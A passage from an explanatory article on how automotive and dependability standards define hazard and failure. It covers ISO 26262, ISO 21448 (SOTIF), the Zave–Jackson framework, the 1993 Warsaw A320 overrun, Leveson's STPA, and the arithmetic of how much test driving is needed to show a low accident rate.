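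Cars also had a driver who could step in when something went wrong. Schildbach says the standard rests on a tacit assumption that a car reaches a safe state once the electronics detect a fault and switch the function off. This usually works if a person is steering. For highly automated vehicles, Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general, because the occupant may be blind or unable to drive. In the motorway example, that would move the gentler design's rating back towards ASIL D, although the driver behind could still help to avoid the crash.

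But the driver's presence is a weak reason for treating malfunctions differently from other dangerous behaviour. ISO describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The people in and around the car have as much time to react as they would if a short circuit had applied the brakes, so the two events are equally hard to control. The driver can make up for many imperfections in a slow-acting function, such as cruise control that follows a little too closely, which probably explains why the gap caused little trouble for years.

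The third and strongest reason is practical. An engineer can list and test departures from a stated intention far more easily than all the ways the intention itself might be dangerous. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, explain this through the difference between verification and validation. Verification compares a system with a description that someone could, at least in principle, write out completely. For a brake pedal, the description is short, because it only has to state how much deceleration a given pressure should produce. Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose in the real world, and nobody can write out everything that might happen on a public road.

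Even an analysis limited to malfunctions can become unmanageably large for a driverless vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues report that Bagschik and colleagues followed the ISO 26262 instructions closely for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Engineers combine each malfunction with each situation, so 50 malfunctions and 400 situations, to take invented figures, already make 20,000 combinations.

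Many of these combinations are duplicates. A car may drift into oncoming traffic because it misjudged the lane, planned a bad path, sent the wrong steering signal or had a defective wheel, but the movement is the same in each case. Graubohm and colleagues propose that engineers start from the movement instead. They list six basic deviations, which are missing or improper acceleration, missing or improper braking, and missing or improper changes of direction. With 400 situations, that makes 2,400 combinations. The method can also identify deviations that no single malfunction would cause, so it is broader than HARA as ISO describes it. However, it still needs a description of the desired behaviour in every scenario, and Graubohm and colleagues assume, as in HARA, that this behaviour does not lead to any hazard.

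Poddey and colleagues describe a further problem with testing against a stated intention, which is that the assumptions behind a specification usually shape the tests as well. If engineers forgot about motorcycles in the specification, they will probably forget them again in the tests. The system then passes, and the result seems to confirm a false assumption. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it more harmful than missing evidence.

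ISO kept the restricted definition of hazard in the second edition of ISO 26262. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need to complement the failure-oriented approach emerged during the revision, between 2016 and 2018. A separate working group took up the problem, and its work became ISO 21448.

### What "design intent" means

"Design intent" in the phrase "with respect to its design intent" can mean what the specification contains or what the designers wanted when they wrote it. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the "intended" purpose, which people have explicitly expressed, for instance in a specification, from the "aimed" purpose, which people implicitly expect. They take ISO 26262 to use "intended" in the explicit sense.

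Others read the standard the same way. Putze and colleagues say functional safety deals with risks that arise when items do not comply with their specification, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the hazards in ISO 26262 as those caused by "deviating from the specified behavior". ISO 21448 defines intended functionality as "specified functionality".

"Specification" needs some care here, because engineers write more than one. Suppose the item definition for an emergency braking system calls for braking when there is a vehicle in the car's own lane. Someone later writes a software requirement and leaves out "in the car's own lane", so the car brakes for a lorry parked on the verge. The software does what its requirement specifies, but the item departs from its own definition, so this counts as malfunctioning behaviour on either reading. The two readings diverge only when the mistake is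 in the item definition itself:

| Case | Intent as the written item definition | Intent as what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A short circuit applies the brakes | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| A software requirement leaves out "in the car's own lane" | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| The item definition leaves out the same words | No malfunction | Malfunction |
| The definition calls for braking when the radar reports a vehicle, and the radar mistakes a sign for one | No malfunction | Malfunction |
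| The car brakes hard for a child, as its designers wanted, and the car behind hits it | No malfunction | No malfunction |

If intent means what the designers wanted, ISO 26262 already covers many of the cases that ISO 21448 was written to cover, since designers don't want a car to brake for a road sign. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses of specification or capability, could count as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. On the narrower reading, the third and fourth cases in the table are not hazards under ISO 26262. The last case falls outside the definition on either reading, so settling what "intent" means would not bring harm from correct performance into the standard.

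The wording of ISO 26262 does not settle the matter. In the first edition, a note to the definition of failure listed incorrect specification as a source of failure. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the second edition dropped the note and redefined failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. This change fits the narrower reading. However, malfunctioning behaviour includes "unintended behaviour" as well as failure, so narrowing the definition of failure does not necessarily narrow the definition of hazard. Even careful authors use "malfunctioning behavior" loosely. Poddey and colleagues, for example, apply it to a system that operates as specified but misses its purpose.

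A note in ISO 21448, however, describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the technology. If developers know that low sun dazzles a certain type of camera, then a dazzled camera is behaving much as they expected, and it is harder to call the result a deviation from intended behaviour.

The ambiguity may matter less during HARA than these definitions suggest. Engineers list "brakes without need" as a hazard before they know what could cause it, so it gets a rating and a safety goal on either reading. The ambiguity matters more later, when they search for causes and decide whether they have met the goal. If the radar mistakes a sign for a car and the system brakes fully, it meets a goal of "no full braking unless the system has detected an obstacle" but violates a goal of "no full braking unless there is an obstacle". A team could write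 either goal without noticing that it had chosen between two meanings of intent.

The restriction could also affect a manufacturer's liability in court. Schildbach explains that German law does not hold a manufacturer liable for a defect that could not have been recognized or avoided with the technology of the time, and that ISO 26262 is widely taken to document that technology for functional safety. A manufacturer who read the standard narrowly could show good practice in handling malfunctions but have little defence if the item definition itself was dangerous.

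### The third edition

The 2018 edition remains current, but ISO is working on a third. The comment period for the working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's project entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. Its scope keeps the 2018 sentence covering "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour". The working draft of Part 7, on production and operation, keeps both that sentence and the exclusion of nominal performance. The wording could still change, because committee and national votes have yet to take place. In January 2024, Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027.

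ISO plans to rename Part 3, which contains HARA, from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Ward questions whether engineers can still say what the item is. When ISO wrote the standard, braking and steering were separate systems with clear boundaries. Newer cars run many functions on a few central computers, so a team has to decide where one item ends before it can list how that item might malfunction.

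## When has a system failed, if its specification was wrong?

Computer scientists who study dependability, which is how far people can justifiably rely on a system, say that a system fails when it does not do what it is for, even if it meets its specification. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the best-known version of this view. On this view, an emergency braking system that brakes for a road sign has failed even if its item definition required it to brake. Applying this definition requires someone to decide what the system was for.

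### From fault to failure

Avizienis and colleagues define a system's function as what people intend it to do. Correct service is behaviour that implements the function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure. Suppose a programmer enters the wrong limit in a routine that runs only when a tank is nearly empty. The fault is dormant until the tank runs low, then becomes active and produces a wrong value, which is an error. The error may spread to other values, or disappear if the program overwrites the value before using it. If the error reaches the routine's output, the routine has failed, and its failure is a fault in the larger system, as in IEC 61508.

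The same chain can start in a specification. With the firewater alarm, the fault was the choice to measure pressure, and it became active when someone shut off the water supply and left pressure trapped in the pipe. The error was a normal pressure reading when the supply was off, and the failure was that the alarm did not sound.

For Avizienis and colleagues, faults can include decisions that developers make deliberately and without malice, usually as trade-offs to preserve performance, make a system easier to use or save money. People often recognize such a decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

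Avizienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, without mentioning failure. Yet they classify only faults, errors and failures as threats, and they grade a failure as catastrophic when its harm far exceeds the benefit of correct service. A catastrophe that results from correct service would make a system unsafe by their definition, but their classification of threats does not include it.

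### Specification or function

Jean-Claude Laprie, who led much of the work on this vocabulary, had earlier defined a failure, in his 1992 book, as a "deviation of the delivered service from compliance with the specification" (quoted in Chillarege, 1996, *What Is Software Failure?*). By that definition, the firewater alarm did not fail. Sanders (2006), in *Computer System Analysis*, still taught students that service is proper if the system delivers it as specified, citing the same book, but added that properness depends on the user's viewpoint.

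Chillarege thought the definition worked for hardware, which usually has a reasonable specification, but caused confusion for software, which often has no detailed specification. Companies sorted calls to their service centres into defects, which needed a change to the program, and everything else, such as trouble with installation or use. About 90% of the problems were not classed as defects. Chillarege proposed that software fails when it does not meet the customer's expectation or the customer cannot do useful work with it. This definition would count most of those calls as failures, but Chillarege acknowledged that what counts as a failure would then change, because customers' expectations change as they learn.

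After the 1992 book, Laprie and others turned to the problem of inadequate specifications, and the 2004 definition reflects that work. Under this definition, a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification does not adequately describe the function. Laprie later showed both causes in a single diagram of the chain in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. Avizienis and colleagues call an inadequate description a specification fault, whether the writers left something out or included something wrong. IEC 61508 also treats specification errors as causes of failure.

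The new definition also has a weakness when the specification is in doubt. Avizienis and colleagues say that the specification describes the function, so an engineer then has to find the function somewhere else. They accept that people may recognize a failure only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

### Who judges what the function was

Brian Randell, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, defines failure in a way that allows for this dispute. *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004) says that a system may fail in the sense that another system judges, or could in principle have judged, that what it did or did not do was a failure. The judging system can be a person or an organisation. In a message quoted in *Program Specification* (Morgan, 2020), Randell says that systems "always come in threes", namely the system itself, its environment and the system that judges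 it. Two judges may disagree, one judge may change its judgment, and a further judge may decide that the first one failed.

This leads to a regress, since each judge's decision can be judged by someone else. In practice it stops with whoever has the authority to settle the matter, such as an accident commission or a court of appeal. Avizienis and colleagues expect a board of inquiry or a court to rule on whether a harmful mistake came from incompetence. Such a body can decide who pays and what has to change, but it can still be wrong about what the system was for.

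The words "could in principle" are a bigger problem than the regress, because Randell gives no rule for whose judgement counts. Somebody could judge almost anything a failure, including emergency braking that saves a child but injures a passenger. If every possible judge counts, no harm can be classed as harm from correct performance, because someone would always call the performance incorrect.

### The world, the specification and the requirement

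The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a way to locate a mistake more precisely. Zave recounts that the two began with ideas Jackson had worked on for years, and that the framework reached its mature form in their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the machine, which developers build, from the environment, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines, following their paper, as the part of the real world relevant to the project. The framework relates three descriptions:

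- W, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does
- S, the specification, which describes how the machine should behave where it meets the world
- R, the requirement, which describes what people want to be true in the world

The developers' task is to show that

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S together. Course slides from the University of Waterloo call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. W and S must also be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

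W is necessary because a machine has access to only a small part of the world. The firewater alarm can sense pressure in a pipe, but not whether water is available. R is "staff find out when there is no water" and S is "sound the alarm when the pressure falls below a set value", so W has to include "the pressure falls whenever there is no water".

The argument can fail in three places. The machine may violate S, for example because a wire in the alarm has come loose, which is a failure by any definition. W may also be false, as it was when pressure stayed trapped in the pipe. The alarm then does what its specification says, but the staff still don't find out. The alarm has failed under the 2004 definition, although nothing has failed under the 1992 definition.

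R may also be the wrong thing to want. Suppose the plant stores a metal that burns more fiercely when wet. The alarm sounds, the staff restore the supply, the hoses work and the fire spreads. W was true, the machine satisfied S, and R came about as the engineers had proved it would. Harm from correct performance is of this kind. Checking the formula more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the formula doesn't address whether R is the right requirement.

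A wrong requirement can still be an ordinary mistake. The plant's engineers forgot about the metal and would change R once reminded. The engineers who specified hard braking for a child knew that a car behind might hit the braking car, and they would keep R even after such a collision. In both cases harm occurs with W true and S satisfied, but only the plant's engineers have a requirement to correct.

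### The A320 at Warsaw

It can be hard to tell which part of the argument was wrong, as when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The logic that controlled its thrust reversers and spoilers depended on whether the aircraft had landed, which no sensor could measure directly.

According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers would extend under the same condition, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either rule. The commission says in one place that the wheel brakes depended only on wheel speed, compared with a reference speed calculated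 by the brake computer, but in another that they also required the shock absorbers to be compressed.

Pilots of two aircraft that landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched first, while the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The flight recorders give the sequence:

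| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down, at 170 knots over the ground |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact, at 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers are fully open |
| 15:34:00 | 1,756 m | Reversers start to move |
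| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full effect |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway, at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. Water on the runway and worn tyres made the wheels aquaplane, which reduced grip further. The captain in the right-hand seat died in the impact, and a passenger died from fumes from the fire that followed.

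Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that internet discussions of aircraft accidents often lacked the numbers needed to tell whether an effect, such as the behaviour of a computer, was important. The commission's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the nine-second delay mattered. Over the last 1,275 metres of runway the aircraft slowed from 79.2 to 37.0 metres per second, which gives an average deceleration of

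(79.2² − 37.0²) ÷ (2 × 1,275) ≈ 1.92 m/s²

If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, when it was moving at 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed

87.5² ÷ (2 × 1.92) ≈ 1,990 m

The aircraft would then have stopped about 2,760 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. That 40-metre margin is well within the error of such a simple calculation, and aquaplaning might have been worse at the higher speed. The delay may well have determined whether the aircraft stopped in time, but only because the landing had already used up nearly all of the runway.

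In Zave and Jackson's terms, one natural requirement is that the reversers are available whenever the aircraft is on the runway and never when it is in the air. The specification, S, is the rule about the shock absorbers. W must include the assumption that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway. That assumption was false for nine seconds. The machine satisfied S throughout, and the commission found the aircraft serviceable. On this reading, the specification was wrong, and the braking system failed under the 2004 definition.

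Someone else could take R to be only that the reversers never deploy in the air. That requirement was met for the whole flight, and the Lauda Air crash two years earlier had shown why engineers would want it. The designers might have known that this protection would sometimes cause a delay on the ground, and accepted it. If so, the logic worked properly even when it caused the delay. The accident report does not contain the designers' reasoning, so we cannot tell from it which requirement they had in mind.

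People who judged the accident also disagreed. Before the final report, The Independent wrote that early investigations had found a previously unknown problem in the design of the automatic braking. The commission instead named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the cockpit display showed it, though the tower was passing on out-of-date wind data. The crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission added that design features of the aircraft, and gaps in the operations manual about landing distance at higher speeds, had affected what the crew did. It also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. This strongly suggests that the commission thought the logic could be better, but it did not call the logic a fault.

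### Leveson's case against failure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety engineers rely too heavily on the idea of failure. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an accident very like the one at Warsaw, without naming it, and ask "What aircraft components failed here?", expecting the answer to be none.

According to Leveson and Thomas, traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, assumes that accidents happen because components fail, estimates how likely each one is to fail, and combines the estimates into a reliability figure that is used as a measure of safety. This works if the components are independent and behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas think the method suited older electromechanical systems fairly well but suits software and people badly, because their mistakes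 don't occur at random with a stable probability, and because software lets engineers connect parts in more ways than anyone can foresee.

One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and its software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in the sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software interpreted the noise as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had both behaved as their designers expected.

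A system can also be unreliable but safe. A food-cutting machine whose motor never starts is useless, but it hurts nobody. A more reliable lander would have shut down its engines at 40 metres every time. Improving reliability therefore improves safety only where the required behaviour is safe.

### STPA

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. *What is STPA?* (Leveson, 2013) contrasts STPA with techniques based on reliability theory and says that many of the causes STPA identifies involve no failure. The book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) explains the theory behind STPA.

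The method defines an accident, or loss, as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, which can be death or injury, damage to property, pollution or a failed mission (Thomas, 2013). It defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. This definition does not require a fault, a failure or a departure from intent. It also covers more kinds of damage than ISO 26262 does.

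Thomas (2019) lists four steps. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards and draw the system's boundary. They then model the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, from managers and operators through automated controllers to the physical process. Next, they look for unsafe control actions by asking how each command could lead to a hazard. Finally, they look for scenarios that could cause those actions.

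For Warsaw, the losses would be deaths and a wrecked aircraft. The hazards would include an aircraft that is moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway, and reverse thrust in flight. The third step uses four prompts, which for the command to deploy the reversers might give:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The aircraft is on a short runway and the reversers stay shut |
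| Given | The reversers deploy in the air |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The reversers deploy several seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The reversers close while the aircraft is still moving fast |

In the last step, the analysts would ask why the command might come late. The wings might still be holding the aircraft up, a bank might keep one set of wheels off the ground, or the crew might believe that both main gears were down when only one was. The commission found all of these at Warsaw, and none requires a broken part. The table also lists the dangers of deploying late and of deploying in the air side by side, so the analysts would have to address the conflict between them.

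STPA handles the emergency braking example in the same way. "The car brakes hard while another car is close behind" is an unsafe control action even if the system brakes as specified, so the analysis includes the collision that HARA leaves out. But STPA does not show how to weigh an injury to the passenger's neck against the child's life. It also finds only paths to losses that someone listed in the first step. Choosing those losses is much like choosing R, so an analyst who forgets a type of harm at that step will probably not find it later.

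Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. Leveson developed STPA, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops without describing the studies. The claim that STPA finds causes that involve no failure is easier to accept, because analysts using it look for such causes directly.

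### Can "specification fault" absorb these cases?

Defenders of the older vocabulary can answer Leveson's question about which component failed by pointing to the specification. Ladkin lists specifications among the types of component that make up a commercial aircraft, and argues that the requirements specification is literally part of the system. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, leaving the noise out of the Mars Polar Lander's requirements would be a specification fault, the software's false record of a landing would be an error, and shutting down the engines would be a failure.

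This reply largely succeeds as a point about words. Leveson and Thomas themselves blame such accidents on flawed system designs, and they list software requirements errors among the causes that traditional analysis misses. Their claim that no *part* failed in a crash is compatible with the 2004 definition, under which the *system* did.

Under the broader vocabulary, a reliability target also covers faults in the specification. Such a target describes what people want more fully, but engineers have much less evidence that they have met it. They can test a machine against a written specification before anyone uses it, but a fault in the specification may come to light only through an accident. The A320 in Warsaw had already completed 6,721 flights. If its landing logic was a fault, the fault presumably lay dormant through thousands of landings while the aircraft worked well and passed its inspections,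 and nobody could have counted it in a failure rate beforehand.

Calling the specification a component also does not help engineers find what is wrong with it. They can list the ways a valve might fail, but not all the ways a requirement might be mistaken. STPA's prompts are useful for finding such mistakes, whether or not its users accept Leveson's views about the word "failure".

The reply also works only if the specification contains a mistake. The A320's specification was faulty if its designers overlooked a landing on one set of wheels. But if they considered it and correctly judged that an earlier release would kill more people in the air than it saved on the ground, the specification should stay as it is. The same applies to the car that brakes for the child. Calling these cases specification faults makes "fault" mean any choice that leads to harm, and the word then no longer helps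 to distinguish a bad design from a good one that sometimes hurts people.

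## What did ISO 21448 add?

ISO 21448 added functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in specification or capability, as a cause of hazards in road vehicles. Avizienis and colleagues would call many of these weaknesses specification faults, but ISO gave them their own name and standard.

Driver assistance made this necessary because it depends on a picture of the road that can be wrong even when every part works. According to ISO, danger can arise, for example, when a function perceives its surroundings incorrectly, copes badly with variations in sensor signals or weather, or makes a decision that people do not expect. ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

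Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe an automated car turning right at a T-junction as a pedestrian crossed the street. The software detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly but did not predict the crossing, so the car did not slow down and the human driver had to take over. They also classified more than 2,500 occasions in 2021 when test cars in California dropped out of automated driving. Insufficiencies were the cause five times as often as faults. This ratio is rough, because some companies described the causes in far more detail than others. It also counts dropouts, not accidents, so it is a poor guide to how many injuries each kind of cause would lead to.

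### The 2022 definitions

| Term | Definition in ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|
| Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) | Absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, whether in the intended functionality or in its implementation |
| Hazard | "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" |
| Functional insufficiency | An insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency |
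| Insufficiency of specification | A "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it |
| Performance insufficiency | A "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way |
| Triggering condition | A "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour |

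One of ISO's examples of an insufficiency of specification is an unusual road sign that the specification omits. Its examples of performance insufficiencies include a sensor's limited range and a computer's limited speed. A radar's short range counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to something dangerous, and until someone has established this, ISO calls it a "potential" insufficiency. Most of these terms depend on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines.

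The definitions also cover some misuse by drivers and passengers. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition because it can set off the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, as when a driver falls asleep or a passenger takes off a seat belt. A weakness that leaves the car unable to prevent such misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects, is also a functional insufficiency.

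How much this matters depends on what the driver still has to do. ISO uses a scale of automation from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car also watches the road, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car handles its own emergencies within limited conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere.

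### How the wording changed

ISO began work on the standard in 2016 and published a forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which dealt mainly with emergency intervention systems and Levels 1 and 2. The forerunner used the terms "triggering event" and "performance limitation", but it took most of its vocabulary from ISO 26262 and did not redefine "hazard". One of its notes describes a hazardous event as involving a hazard "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", although the document was meant to go beyond hazards with that cause.

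The draft that ISO sent out for voting, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), had its own definition of hazard, which attributed hazards to hazardous behaviour "of the system". The published edition changed this to behaviour "at the vehicle level". Under the published wording, a wrong radar reading is not hazardous behaviour until it causes the car to do something dangerous. The draft also used "performance limitation" where the published edition uses "performance insufficiency".

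The draft also defined an insufficiency of specification as "leading to" hazardous behaviour, while the published edition says "contributing to". The newer wording fits cases where several weaknesses must combine. For example, a radar that fails to detect stationary vehicles may do no harm as long as the camera detects them.

The definitions now matter for official approval as well as engineering. Putze and colleagues report that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors of such systems to be competent in ISO 21448. German rules for autonomous vehicles treat compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

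A second edition is at an early stage. ISO's working group on functional safety started the project on 14 October 2025, and ISO began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The project page, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the 2022 scope word for word, so it doesn't yet show whether the definitions will change. Beyond road vehicles, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, now a committee draft, will set out similar principles for machines such as excavators.

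### From insufficiency to harm

The chain of causes in ISO 21448 ends the same way as the one in ISO 26262 but starts differently. Fu and colleagues draw the two chains side by side. In the table below, a car brakes hard on a motorway for no good reason, once because of a fault and once because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

| Step | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Fault: a short circuit in the brake controller | Functional insufficiency: the software confuses some road signs with vehicles |
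| What sets it off | Often nothing outside the car | Triggering condition: the car approaches such a sign |
| Effect inside the system | Error and failure: the controller sends a false braking signal | Output insufficiency: the software reports a vehicle ahead |
| Behaviour of the car | Malfunctioning behaviour: it brakes hard | Hazardous behaviour: it brakes hard |
| Hazard | Braking without need | Braking without need |
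| Scenario in which harm is possible | Another car is close behind | Another car is close behind |
| Harm | The cars collide and someone is injured | The cars collide and someone is injured |

The two columns are the same from the moment the car brakes. ISO noted this in 2019 and concluded that engineers can look for hazards in much the same way under both standards. They need different methods to find the causes, because checking the controller for faults will not reveal that a certain sign looks like a lorry.

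ISO treats only the hazard as the source of the harm. The car behind and its driver's failure to stop in time are contributing factors. The resulting hazardous event leads to harm if nobody controls it well enough.

Harm can also depend on more than one insufficiency. In one of ISO's examples, a Level 2 car on a motorway has a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another stops the camera from detecting an inattentive driver. Harm occurs in this example only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive. Engineers who studied the steering and the camera separately could easily underestimate the danger.

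### Ice falling from a lorry

Putze and colleagues work through a case in which an automated car follows a lorry with plates of ice on it. The case combines a performance insufficiency in the sensing with an insufficiency of specification in the planning:

| Step | Sensing | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The car can only partly observe the load of a vehicle in front | The specified evasive manoeuvre for falling loads is inadequate |
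| Triggering condition | There is ice on the lorry | Ice falls from the lorry |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not adjust its distance | The car makes the evasive manoeuvre |
| Hazard | The distance to the lorry is wrong for the conditions | The car endangers a vehicle in the next lane, or swerves dangerously |
| Possible harm | The ice hits the car and injures the people inside | People are injured in a collision with the ice or another vehicle, or when the car rolls over |

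The hazardous behaviour in the sensing column is an omission, since the car carries on as before. Putze and colleagues say that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. The falling ice turns the existing hazard of the short gap into a hazardous event in one column, and is the triggering condition for the swerve in the other.

Putze and colleagues call the short gap the hazard, rather than the collision, although some of the standard's own examples treat collisions as hazards. They do so because engineers who identify the danger early in the chain of events can still design something to interrupt it, such as emergency braking.

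The remedy does not have to match the type of insufficiency. Engineers might fit a better sensor, or keep the existing one and specify a longer gap behind lorries in freezing weather. If they already knew that the car could not detect the ice, the specification was arguably insufficient too. The planning problem is harder to remove. Swerving can also prevent an injury, so the engineers cannot simply forbid it and have to specify when and how the car should swerve.

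### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The ice-plate scenario is in Area 3 until somebody thinks of it or a test car encounters it. It then moves to Area 2, and to Area 1 once the developers have changed the car so that it handles the ice safely or restricted its use so that the scenario no longer arises. Scenarios in Area 4 need no work because the car already handles them safely.

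In a repeated cycle, engineers specify the function, identify hazardous behaviour and look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that cause it. They then modify the function, test it in the known scenarios and search for unknown ones. In 2022, ISO added a stage in which they monitor the car after it goes on sale and deal with any new problems.

ISO gave examples of possible modifications in 2019. In one, a large object sticking out of the open boot could hit something during automatic parking, so the designers allow the parking function to work only when the boot is shut. In another, the software recognizes a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. A separate braking system with its own sensors and processing can prevent the collision.

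ISO 21448 does not require the hazardous areas to be empty. In its example of emergency braking, ISO accepts the risk from a drinks can moving in front of the car because it assumes this is very rare. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) reports that industry experts thought it unlikely that anyone would eliminate Area 3 completely. The diagram can mislead people who measure progress by counting scenarios, because a developer could remove a hundred rare ones and leave a common one that causes most of the injuries.

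### How much testing is enough

Developers therefore need a way to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. Engineers ask only whether a hazardous event could injure someone and whether people could generally control it. If it could and they could not, engineers have to set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per hour. One common criterion is that the new system should be at least as good as existing ones. Putze and colleagues say that this could count as a step backwards from the finer ratings in ISO 26262, and that ISO 21448 does not explain the change. They also point out that ISO 21448 lets developers assess every risk without numbers.

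For those who do use numbers, ISO gave a formula in 2019 for the length of a test drive. Suppose that dangerous events occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

At 95% confidence, this probability should be no more than 5% if the true rate is as high as λ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

A test of T hours without an event therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. To demonstrate a rate below one per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of driving without an event. A hundred cars driving nonstop would take nearly three and a half years. A million hours without an event would give only 63% confidence.

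The calculation assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. The test also has to resemble real use. Cars driven only in summer, for example, would never meet a lorry shedding ice. The software has to stay the same throughout, and somebody has to notice every event. If one event occurs during the test, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours under the same assumptions. The driving still needed after an early event can therefore be longer than the entire original test, as ISO warned.

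Simulation can replace some of the driving. It is good at producing variations of scenarios engineers have already found, but less reliable for finding scenarios nobody thought to include in the simulator.

Counting hazardous behaviour instead of injuries also shortens the test. According to Putze and colleagues, an annex to the 2022 edition estimates the rate of severe harm by multiplying the rate of the behaviour by the probabilities that the situation is dangerous, that nobody regains control and that the harm is severe. In an invented example, the tolerable rate is one severe injury in 100 million hours and each of the three probabilities is one in ten. The car may then brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours, and the test takes 300,000 hours instead of 300 million.

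Putze and colleagues object that the three probabilities depend on the car being tested. An automated car that prefers motorways, for instance, will spend more time behind lorries. The formula also allows for only one hazardous behaviour, whereas falling ice can injure people either because the car was too close or because it swerved badly. They propose adding up all the combinations:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(event | behaviour, trigger) × P(harm | event, behaviour, trigger)

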